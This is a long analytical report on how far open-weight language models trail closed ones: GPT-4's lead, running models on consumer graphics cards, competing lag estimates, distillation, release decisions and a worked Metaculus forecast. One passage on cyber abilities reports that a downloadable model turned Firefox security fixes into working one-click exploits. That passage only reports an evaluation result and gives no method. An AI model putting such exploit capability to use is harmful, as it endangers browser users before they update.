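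Epoch AI collected scores that show roughly how close the answer was. They include the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which rated somewhat below the original on Chatbot Arena. Google's Gemma 2 27B, from June 2024, just fits on the card at 4 bits. It beat that GPT-4 by 5 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and by 11 points on Arena, but both leads are small enough to be doubtful. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4, from December 2024, led by 26 percentage points on GPQA Diamond but trailed by 17 points on Arena, as one would expect from a model that is better at exams than at ordinary requests.

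Gemma 3 27B was the first of these models to lead clearly on both GPQA Diamond, by 12 percentage points, and Arena, by 88 points. Google released it on 12 March 2025, so it could have counted if "by March 2025" meant the end of the month, but not if it meant 1 March. The scores also probably come from unquantized versions, so the market's creator would have needed to test a 4-bit copy before resolving Yes.

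Mistral released another candidate, Mistral Small 3.1, five days later and said it would fit on a single RTX 4090 "once quantized". Willison (2025), in *165 posts tagged “local-llms”*, had not yet seen quantized copies in the two formats he looked for, or independent confirmation of Mistral's scores. People with the right skills can quantize a model themselves, so the rules should specify whether a ready-made copy has to exist by the deadline.

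### How far consumer cards trail the best models

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card match the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its researchers Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson set a size limit of 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the best consumer card, and 40 billion after the RTX 5090 replaced it. They collected scores for the strongest open-weight models under the limit and for the best models overall. For each measure, they fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and calculated the average distance between the two lines.

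| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 12.4 months |

These four results are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score, includes both MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA Diamond. The lag is by far the longest on Arena. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the lag on exams. For someone who wants to replace a closed model, 12 months is probably the safer figure.

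Epoch AI also counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory, which puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage, and it left out some models for lack of scores. Including the missing models could shorten the estimated lag. Other choices favour the small models. Epoch AI calculated size limits for 4-bit copies but took scores from leaderboards and developers, who normally test models at higher precision. It also assumed a text of 8,000 tokens, and a longer text leaves less room for weights.

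The average lag of 6 to 12 months doesn't fit GPT-4 very well. Adding it to March 2023 gives a date between September 2023 and March 2024, but no model for a consumer graphics card was close by then. Gemma 2 27B came 15 months after the original GPT-4, and Gemma 3 27B came 24 months after it. One reason may be that small open models were improving faster than the leading ones, gaining about 125 Arena points a year compared with 80, so the gap was wider in the early years. A 2023 forecast based on the later average would have been too optimistic about GPT-4.

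Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes newer estimates for open models of any size but no update for consumer cards. The other evidence from 2026 is informal. In *166 posts tagged “local-llms”*, Willison (2026) reports running Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. Osman, a speaker at a conference held by AI Engineer (2026), claimed that 27B models on an RTX 3090, an older 24 GB card, now surpass Meta's 405B model. He didn't name a test, but the claim is plausible given how quickly small models had improved by 2025.

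IBM Research's *The future of AI is in your hands* describes laptops with 128 GB of memory that can run models with nearly 200B parameters. That agrees with the memory rule, since 200B weights at 0.54 bytes each take up 108 GB. A question that runs for several years should specify the amount of memory, because "a laptop" means something very different in 2026 than it did in 2023.

### Wording a local-use condition

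Vague descriptions of the machine make forecasts hard to interpret, even when the technology is well known. In July 2025 traders on Manifold gave a 37% chance that a model of at least GPT-4's capability would run on "a portable device" by 2027. Seven months earlier, Willison had made a good case that a laptop, which is portable, could already run one. The traders may have been thinking of phones. Manifold's *What year will an o3-mini level model first run on a phone?* is clearer because it names the type of device and requires comparable scores on most benchmarks, though people could still disagree about what counts as a "reasonable consumer phone".

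A condition for one consumer card could require that, before the deadline, a member of the public can download a file that runs on a single unmodified RTX 4090, using publicly available software, with all the weights in the card's memory. The same file must handle texts of 8,000 tokens, write at least five tokens a second, and match gpt-4-0314 on the stated tests. A condition for a laptop or workstation would name the machine and its amount of memory instead of the card.

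Five tokens a second is roughly reading speed. A company that wants to process thousands of documents would need a much higher minimum speed, while someone worried about misuse might set no minimum, because a criminal can leave a computer running overnight. A rented server should also count when assessing misuse, since the people most likely to do harm with a model won't limit themselves to their hardware at home.

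## Measuring how long open models take to catch up

Open-weight models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card have trailed the best closed models by 6 to 12 months on average, but they took longer than that to reach GPT-4. Estimates for open-weight models of any size vary even more, from about three months to more than a year. Most researchers use the same basic method, so their estimates differ largely because they choose different tests and different criteria for when one model has caught up with another.

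### Starting and stopping the clock

To measure a lag, a researcher picks a test and a score. The clock starts when a closed model first reaches that score and stops when an open-weight model does:

lag at score s = date an open-weight model first reaches s − date a closed model first reaches s

One test can yield many lags, because the researcher can repeat the measurement at 50%, 55%, 60% and so on.

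OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The model scored higher on several tests than any earlier model had. DeepSeek's R1 reached several of those scores on 20 January 2025, so the lag for them was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

Plotting lags over time requires deciding whether those 4.3 months belong to January or September. A backward-looking measure assigns them to January, as the age of the closed models that the best open model had just matched. If the measure is forward-looking, they belong to September and show how long the best closed model at that time kept its lead.

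The two measures can give different answers on the same day. When R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI had already released the full version of o1, on 5 December 2024, and open models had not yet caught up with it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 139.6 and o1 scored 140.6, according to Epoch AI. If that near tie counts as catching up, o1 kept its lead for 5.7 months, but nobody could have known this in January.

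A forecaster usually wants the forward-looking lag, because the question is when open models will reach a level that closed models have already reached. But open models have so far matched only some of the recent closed models, and those are the ones with the shortest lags. Averaging only those lags makes open models seem to catch up faster than they do.

GPT-4 was once such an unfinished case. It ranked first from the start on *clembench*, a benchmark in which models play conversational games. *clembench-2024* (2024) reports that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by 55 points in June 2023, 41 in November and 25 in May 2024. An average of completed catch-ups on this test would therefore still have excluded GPT-4 fourteen months after its release. The shrinking gap was useful evidence that open models were improving. However, part of the gain came from following the games'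 formatting rules better, and a single model, Llama 3 70B, accounted for the last drop.

A gap in benchmark scores doesn't translate directly into months. Epoch AI reported that o1 beat Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 29 on a set of hard mathematics problems. Despite these large margins, R1 came out less than seven weeks after o1.

### How long GPT-4's lead lasted

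Several measures agree fairly well about the original GPT-4:

| Measure | Open-weight model that caught up | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, counting near ties | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | About 14 months |
| Epoch AI's 2024 report | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 16 months |
| Estimated training compute | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 16 months |
| WeirdML | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | More than a year |
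| clembench | None by May 2024 | More than 14 months |

Epoch AI's report came out in November 2024. TIME quoted its lead researcher, Ben Cottier, as saying that the best open model was on par with closed models "but with a lag of about one year". The 16-month lag for GPT-4 was longer than the report's general estimate.

WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems that a model has to solve by writing code. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports the WeirdML result and warns that it is extrapolated from very little data.

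Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training. For most language models it is roughly

compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-4 340B, from June 2024, used about 1.8 × 10²⁵, so it may have reached GPT-4's compute a month before Llama did. However, this method compares only training compute, and a model trained with a lot of compute can still be mediocre.

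The ECI result depends on a generous rule, since Epoch AI counts a model as having caught up if the difference in scores isn't statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2 therefore counts as having caught up with GPT-4, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. Llama 3.1 405B scored 128, so an open model would have caught up by July 2024 even under a rule that required a higher score than GPT-4's.

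Llama 3.1 405B was also almost level on the ECI with GPT-4o, which was only 2.3 months old. Its release therefore gives a lag of 16 months when measured from the original GPT-4, but only 2.3 months when measured from GPT-4o. One release could catch up with both because closed models had improved so little, from 126 for the original GPT-4 to 128 for GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis attributes this plateau to OpenAI building GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to be cheaper and faster.

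### Later estimates

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 are mostly well below GPT-4's figure:

| Measure | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, models since January 2023 | October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| ECI, January to May 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| 9 public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| 8 private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
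| Four tests of AI agents, combined | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months |

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were on average 3.5 months behind the best closed ones on its index. Epoch AI put the 90% confidence interval at between 1.1 and 5.3 months. It plotted the best open and closed scores over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. The average vertical distance, or gap in score, was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. For about seven weeks in the summer of 2024 there was almost no gap, because Llama 3.1 405B was level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini. An average of 3.5 months can therefore include both a gap of zero and GPT-4's 14-month gap.

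Epoch AI used a different procedure for its May 2026 estimate. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

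That rule is lenient because a model with only a 10% chance of being better would pass. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Six months fits better with the average gap of 8 points, because closed models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that rate 8 points take a little over six months.

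The rise from three months to four is not good evidence that the gap is growing, because four months is within the earlier estimate's confidence interval and the two estimates come from different procedures.

**Public and private benchmarks.** A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the lag at about 110 scores. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Both lags had been growing since R1's release in January 2025. Many benchmarks don't include every important model, so the comparison left out scores where an untested model would probably have changed the lag. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those judgements, and the people running the comparison sometimes overruled it. They published their data and reasons so others can check the choices, but a different judge might have kept different scores.

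**A combined index.** *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and kept only open models that beat every earlier open model, 23 of the 324 tracked. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. By June 2026 it had fallen to 3.4 months, the time between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. This suggests the gap has narrowed since early 2025, while the comparison of 17 benchmarks suggests it has widened.

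**SemiAnalysis's three eras.** In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about the trend. They work for SemiAnalysis, a consultancy that sells financial projections for Anthropic and OpenAI. They argue that every benchmark belongs to a period, so they divided the history of language models into three eras and chose four tests for the first and the third, and a separate set for the second. They scaled each test's results so that the best in the era was 100, then averaged the tests with equal weight.

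| Era | First closed model | Open model that caught up | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo (75.7) | Llama 3.1 405B (86) | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | R1, May 2025 version (78) | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (56.3) | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 (72.4) | 6 months |

The 17 months are counted from March 2023, when OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era and call the trend "remarkably consistent".

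Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and with GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the lag fell by less than a third between the second era and the third. The first lag also depends on which open models the researchers tested. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had passed a late 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo by June 2024. An earlier open model may well have passed it sooner, which would make the first lag shorter and the halving less clear.

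Their method also measures how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era, and by then better closed models exist. When R1's May 2025 update passed o1-preview, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already ahead.

Cloutier and colleagues admit that a model with a higher score isn't necessarily more useful. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They say Anthropic has better software around its model and developers can easily train for public benchmarks.

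### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek-V3's measured lag behind closed models depends heavily on the comparison used. On the Artificial Analysis index, it came out 9.8 months after Claude 3 Opus, the first closed model at its level. Cloutier and colleagues treat it as equal to GPT-4o, which came out 7.5 months before it. In Epoch AI's table, the first closed models to score as high are o1-mini and o1-preview, which came out about 3.5 months before it.

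Most of that spread probably reflects the tests rather than the model. yaroslavvb warns that the version of the index used is anchored to today's hard benchmarks, where older models score low and their ranking is noisy. If Claude 3 Opus had scored slightly lower, the lag would have been measured from a later model. On the ECI, Claude 3 Opus is more than five points below DeepSeek-V3. The 9.8-month peak is therefore weak evidence that open models were unusually far behind at the end of 2024.

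The measured delay can depend as much on how the researcher defines catching up as on the test. R1 reached some of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months, but SemiAnalysis required a higher average over a whole set of tests, which took 8.5 months.

The result also depends on whether the researcher compares the best models or typical ones. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) examines a benchmark for cyber defence. Under the benchmark's own scoring, the median open-weight model led the median closed one at two stages, 0.63 to 0.43 and 0.92 to 0.80. Under new metrics, the median closed model led at both, 0.70 to 0.63 and 0.96 to 0.84. But the best open and best closed models were within 0.04 of each other on each new metric, so a company choosing one model would see little difference between them.

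When one closed model is far ahead of the others, how far behind open models appear can depend on which closed model they are compared with. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a paper from a developer of open models, reports a test of how well models find issues. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of them, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5%. The other leading closed models found between 51.9% and 54.1%. GLM-5.3 was therefore 26 points behind OpenAI's best model but less than 3 behind Anthropic's. Of the 47 serious issues, GLM-5.3 found 42, more than any closed model except Astra, which found 45.

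The difference between public and private tests is probably real, because it is large and has a plausible cause. Developers of open models may train more heavily for public benchmarks, or do less to keep test questions out of their training data. Epoch AI also suspects heavier training for public benchmarks, so it thinks its four-month estimate may be too low.

Other problems could make the private lag look too long. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run open models through hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a faulty setup there can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. *K2-Horizon* avoided this by running the open models on its researchers' own servers. Some private test questions have also reached the developers of closed models. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set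 of visual puzzles, sent its questions to closed models through their developers' servers. If this raised closed models' scores, the lag was measured from too early a date.

Release dates also complicate the measurement, because developers hold finished models back for different lengths of time. Cloutier and colleagues say that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Measuring from that date would add seven months to the lag behind GPT-4, though a fair comparison would also have to use the date Meta finished training Llama 3.1 405B. For a question about public downloads, release dates are the right ones to use for open models. Training dates, and models that are never released, matter more for measuring how far ahead closed developers are.

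The average lag also depends on when it is measured. When Kimi K2.6 was released in April 2026, it was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to beat it on the ECI. If no better open model had appeared by 28 May, the lag on that day would have been more than six months. Epoch AI's daily average includes this waiting time, whereas measuring only when a new open model comes out omits it.

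These differences leave the trend since January 2025 unsettled. The claim that GPT-4's lead lasted more than a year is much safer, because every measure with a result for GPT-4 supports it. The estimates for 2026, including those from private tests, are all shorter than that. Closed developers have usually reached new levels of capability first, though open models have sometimes caught up.

### Cyber attacks and other specific abilities

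An average over many subjects is a poor guide to any one ability. Epoch AI maintains a separate index for cyber capabilities. In October 2026, it found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, matched the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reportedly gave a range of 4 to 7 months, but its method is unconfirmed.

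Even a model that is half a year behind can be dangerous. After Firefox's makers publish a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the weakness before users receive the update. In a test reported by Epoch AI at the end of October 2026, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

The lag was similar for a very different skill. On Epoch AI's test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, the top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. The two lags may be similar only by coincidence, since the tests have little in common.

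### How open developers catch up

Developers of open models can match a closed model by using as much compute as its developer did, or by getting the same quality from less. Open models caught up with GPT-4 in both ways. Meta used about 1.8 times GPT-4's estimated compute to train Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V2 used about 21 billion of its weights per token and trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula above. That is about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, and DeepSeek-V2 came within a point of GPT-4 on the ECI.

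DeepSeek achieved this partly by training on far more text per weight. In 2022, researchers at Google's DeepMind working on a model called Chinchilla estimated that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best results from about 20 training tokens per weight. DeepSeek-V2 was trained on about 390 tokens for each weight it uses at a time, and Llama 3 70B on about 210 per weight. Epoch AI found that this ratio had grown 3.1-fold a year in open-weight models since 2022. A model trained at a higher ratio than Chinchilla's needs more training compute to reach the same quality, but it is smaller, so it costs less to run and fits on cheaper hardware.

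Training on more data per weight can't explain the whole saving, because the amount used exceeds the ratio that makes the best use of training compute. Better data and better methods must account for the rest. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design also reduced the amount of calculation.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers how far such savings can go. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Ho asks whether companies with a tenth of the compute could compete by inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, or training on the output of better models.

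He doubts that they invent faster. Limited compute pushes researchers to use it efficiently, and DeepSeek has developed several influential techniques. But testing ideas also takes compute, and the richest companies pay more for talent. OpenAI and Google developed reasoning models and most of the other major advances.

Other developers can clearly copy leading AI models. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information about its design. Their version scored about 80% on one measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. After OpenAI showed with o1 that reasoning models worked, several companies built their own within months.

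However, a copier still has to work out the details and then train a model, which Ho suggests might take three months, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. The training time is also a reason to doubt that SemiAnalysis's halving can continue for long, since another halving would bring the lag down to between two and three months, about as long as the training run alone. Leaders can also copy open developers more easily than open developers can copy them, because anyone can inspect an open model.

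### How much distillation explains

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the strict sense, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders using a closed model usually get only the finished text, but people commonly use the term for training on that text too. Anthropic has accused Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

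Distillation doesn't take much data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained 10,000 tokens, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much. Nathan Lambert, a researcher cited by Epoch AI, thinks this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

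The results with R1 show both the power of the method and its limits. The students were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Model | Weights used per token | MATH | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% | 28.9% |

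MATH and AIME are both mathematics tests, but AIME is much harder. The 7-billion-parameter student model scored less than 5 points below R1 on MATH but 22 points below it on GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge. Someone who looked only at MATH would conclude that distillation had transferred nearly all of R1's ability.

Ho therefore looks for savings that hold across many subjects, but finds only rough evidence. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Other parts of its training may have contributed, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six in this case. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini came close to GPT-5, which voters preferred only about 56% of the time. GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer weights, but OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, and GPT-5 mini is considerably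 worse on some tests.

Ho tentatively concludes that distillation makes up for a several-fold disadvantage in compute, but probably not a ten-fold one. For instance, if distillation cut the compute a developer needed to a quarter, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would still need 2.5 times as much as it had. The student model also needs training by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, and this requires its own computing infrastructure.

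Cloutier and colleagues seem to give distillation more weight. They write that no advance stays secret forever, "especially when you factor in distillation", but they don't separate its effect from that of copying methods. The dispute matters for policy and forecasts. If open developers catch up mainly through distillation, closed developers could lengthen the lag by restricting who can use their best models. Such restrictions would achieve much less if open developers mostly rely on published methods and their own compute.

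Llama 3.1 405B's catching up with GPT-4 supports Ho's emphasis on compute. Meta probably used more compute to train it than OpenAI used for GPT-4, so distillation isn't needed to explain how it caught up. DeepSeek-V2 is harder to interpret, because its low training compute could reflect better methods, training on other models' outputs, or both.

### The decision to release

If a company trains a model as good as the best closed ones but keeps the weights private, open models still haven't caught up. Many companies have changed their minds about releasing weights. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. Baidu moved in the opposite direction and released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing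 DeepSeek's example.

One developer's decision about whether to publish its weights can change the measured lag by months. According to Epoch AI's table, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, and the first closed models to score as high, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had come out two months earlier. If Meta had published the weights, open models would have been two months behind on that day. Instead, the best open-weight model that month was Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 and lagged by five months. Forecasters who rely on past lags therefore also assume that at least one capable developer will still want to give its model away.

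## Setting a probability in advance and scoring it

A forecaster who opened the Metaculus question on its first day, 28 September 2023, had none of the lag estimates that researchers published from 2024 onwards. The forecaster could use one case in which open models had caught up with a closed one, another in which they were about halfway there, rough figures for the cost of training, and a newspaper report about Meta's plans. A reasonable forecast was possible from this evidence, but it had to leave a lot of room for uncertainty.

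### The two earlier lags

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' series of case studies on GPT-3 and eight similar models, dates the first better model, DeepMind's Gopher, to seven months later. DeepMind did not release Gopher. The first equally good model that Rethink Priorities counts as open-sourced was Meta's OPT-175B, which came out in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3.

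Twenty-three months is too short under the wording Metaculus later used. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) explains that Meta published the versions with up to 66 billion weights but gave the full 175-billion version only to researchers who asked for it. BLOOM, a model of about the same size that anyone could download, came out in July 2022, roughly 25 months after GPT-3. Even that figure holds only if BLOOM was as good as GPT-3, which its size alone does not establish.

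OPT-175B also matched GPT-3 only loosely. Without solved examples in the prompt, it did about as well as GPT-3 on 10 tasks and worse on three, and its results on three more were erratic. When the prompt included examples, it did worse on average. A strict resolver might therefore have waited even longer to decide that a model had matched GPT-3.

The other case suggested a much shorter lag, of about eight months. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, appeared in November 2022, and Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. By September, according to The Decoder's *Meta to release GPT-4 competition as open-source model next year*, Llama 2 had reached GPT-3.5's level in some applications, which is a lower standard than "at least as capable".

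Two cases are a small sample and may not have been a good guide to GPT-4. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the Rethink Priorities series, found that developers at first got GPT-3-like models mainly through their own incremental research, and that after the release of OPT-175B most people downloaded a replica. It warned that this pattern would probably change for later state-of-the-art models.

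DeepMind had beaten GPT-3 within seven months, but GPT-4 had gone six and a half months without a clear equal, open or closed. This was a small reason to expect a somewhat longer wait this time.

### What a match would cost

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. A rough calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. Unofficial estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × weights × tokens, gives 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, for Meta's largest LLaMA model. GPT-4 therefore took about 37 times as much compute. Training LLaMA used 2,048 processors for 21 days, or about a million processor-hours, so a GPT-4-sized run on the same hardware would take about 38 million. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 per processor-hour, the final run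 would cost about $57 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and testing.

Besides money, a developer needed enough processors. The run would have taken more than two years on Meta's 2,048, so finishing in a little over three months required about 16,000 of the same processors. Large runs also break down. While training OPT-175B on 992 processors, Zhang and colleagues had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines in two months. By the same formula, GPT-4 used more than 60 times as much computation as OPT-175B.

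Only the largest technology companies, a handful of start-ups and perhaps some governments could attempt this, and most of them sold access to their models and had an obvious reason to keep the weights private. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had just published Falcon 180B, which showed that Meta was not the only rich developer willing to give a large model away. Still, a forecast made in September 2023 depended heavily on what Meta would do.

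### The report about Meta's plans

On 10 September 2023 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Meta was working on a model to rival OpenAI's best. The same day, SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms reportedly building open-source generative AI system to rival OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2023) described the model as open-source and probably as powerful as GPT-4. According to The Decoder, Meta was installing Nvidia's newest AI processors, H100s, in its data centres and expected to begin training in early 2024. Zuckerberg reportedly intended to keep making the Llama models free for most uses.

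Two weeks earlier, Jason Wei, an engineer at OpenAI, had posted a similar claim from a conversation overheard at a Meta social event. Someone there said that Meta planned to make Llama 3 as good as GPT-4 and would still open-source it. *AI #27*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, reproduces the post with Wei's later corrections. Another person present thought Wei had made the remark sound harsher than it was, but Wei still believed the substance was right.

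The two stories together were weaker evidence than they looked, because both probably came from people at Meta who knew the same plan. They were good evidence of what Meta intended in the late summer of 2023, but much poorer evidence of what it would finish. Inquirer's *Meta is developing new, more powerful AI system* included a warning that details of the planned system could still change.

The timetable was tight as well. If training began in February 2024 and took four months, Meta would have had about seven months to finish further training, safety testing and release by the end of 2024. That would have allowed for an ordinary delay, but a failed training run would probably have pushed the release into 2025.

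### Reasons for doubt

Meta could afford the model, but it would earn little directly from giving it away, and higher spending would be harder to justify to shareholders. The Decoder also thought GPT-4 would be much harder to match than GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 reportedly combined 16 expert networks of about 111 billion weights each. But a rival did not have to copy that design, so the cost of training was a better guide to the difficulty than GPT-4's size.

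Pressure over safety was rising. Two US senators had already written to Zuckerberg about the first LLaMA leak, and Yudkowsky responded to Wei's post with a call for regulation. But the people most worried about open release did not control Meta, and opinions differed even at OpenAI. The person who posts as Roon wrote that an open-source GPT-4 would be "more or less fine".

The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time. *AI #27* argues that a law strict enough to prevent companies from offering a model through an API would also rule out open release, since a developer has even less control over a downloaded model. It gives the hypothetical example of regulators fining Meta 2% of its global revenue each time someone strips the safeguards from Llama 3 and uses it to spread misinformation. This was a serious long-run concern, but it deserved less weight for a deadline 15 months away,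 because legislators had not agreed on a text and companies usually get time to comply.

The most important doubt was whether Meta would release the model after training it. Zuckerberg planned to release it, but no contract bound him and he could change his mind, since Meta could sell a model good enough to compete with OpenAI's.

### A worked forecast

One way to combine all this is to treat the lag as uncertain and calculate the probability that it ends before the deadline. The inputs below are illustrative, and another careful forecaster could have chosen different ones.

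The deadline fell 21.6 months after GPT-4's release, and 6.5 of those months had passed. We can assume a median lag of 18 months, which lies between the two earlier cases and would put the downloadable model's release in September 2024, in keeping with Meta's reported schedule. We can model the lag as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, because a delay can't be negative but can last for years. A standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale gives about a two-thirds chance of a lag between 12 and 27 months.

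The chance of a lag no longer than t months is

Φ(ln(t / median) / 0.4)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The calculation then has four steps:

1. For the deadline, ln(21.6 / 18) / 0.4 = 0.46, and Φ(0.46) is about 67.6%.
2. For the day the question opened, ln(6.5 / 18) / 0.4 = −2.55, and Φ(−2.55) is about 0.5%.
3. No such model had appeared by then, so the forecaster removes that 0.5% and rescales the rest: (67.6 − 0.5) / (100 − 0.5) = 67.4%. This is the chance of an official release in time.
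4. Add a separate 5% chance that a model of sufficient quality leaks. The question resolves No only if neither happens, so the total is 1 − (0.326 × 0.95), or about 69%.

Changing the median alters the answer a great deal:

| Median lag | Official release in time | With a 5% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 86% | 86% |
| 18 months | 67% | 69% |
| 24 months | 40% | 43% |

A forecaster who trusted the GPT-3 case would have leaned towards the last row and bet on No, while one impressed by Llama 2's quick progress would have been close to certain of Yes. The probability also depends on the spread of possible delays. With a median of 18 months and a log standard deviation of 0.6, the chance of an official release falls to 60%, because more of the probability lies in very long delays.

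The formula also assumes that somebody will eventually release such a model. If a forecaster saw a 15% chance that every capable developer would keep its weights private until after the deadline, and had not already allowed for this in the median, the 67% would fall to 57% and the total to 59%.

### Leaks and releases may go together

Step 4 treats a leak and an official release as independent, but they probably aren't. A company preparing to publish a model sends copies to partners and hosting firms, so a leak is more likely when an official release is near. Such a leak adds little to the chance of Yes. If leaks happened only when the official release also arrived on time, the total would stay at 67%.

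The opposite is also possible. A developer might decide against publication and share the weights with selected researchers, as Meta did with the first LLaMA, so the public could get them only through a leak. If leaks happened only where no official release came in time, the chances of a release and of a leak would add up to 72%.

Under these inputs, the true probability is therefore between 67% and 72%. A forecaster with an extra hour should have used it to examine the median lag rather than leaks.

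### How the forecasts moved

In the limited archived record, the last Metaculus community forecast is 99%, with the middle half of forecasters between 92% and 99.9%. The community's forecast in September 2023 and how it changed afterward are unconfirmed. The 99% is little evidence of foresight, because the question stayed open until the day Llama 3.1 405B came out and people could have raised their forecasts that morning.

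Under the worked model, the forecast should have fallen with each month that passed without a release or other news. By 1 July 2024, after 15.6 months with no official release, it would have dropped from 67% to 49%. A forecaster needed a reason to stay at 67% or go higher, and there were some. Several companies had matched GPT-4 with closed models by March 2024, and in April Meta announced that it was training a model with more than 400 billion weights. That announcement removed much of the doubt about whether Meta could build the model, but not about whether it would publish the weights in time.

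Within hours of Llama 3.1's release, some developers on the forum Hacker News judged it to be at or near the level of GPT-4o, according to Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*. Metaculus resolved its question the same day, too soon for much independent testing.

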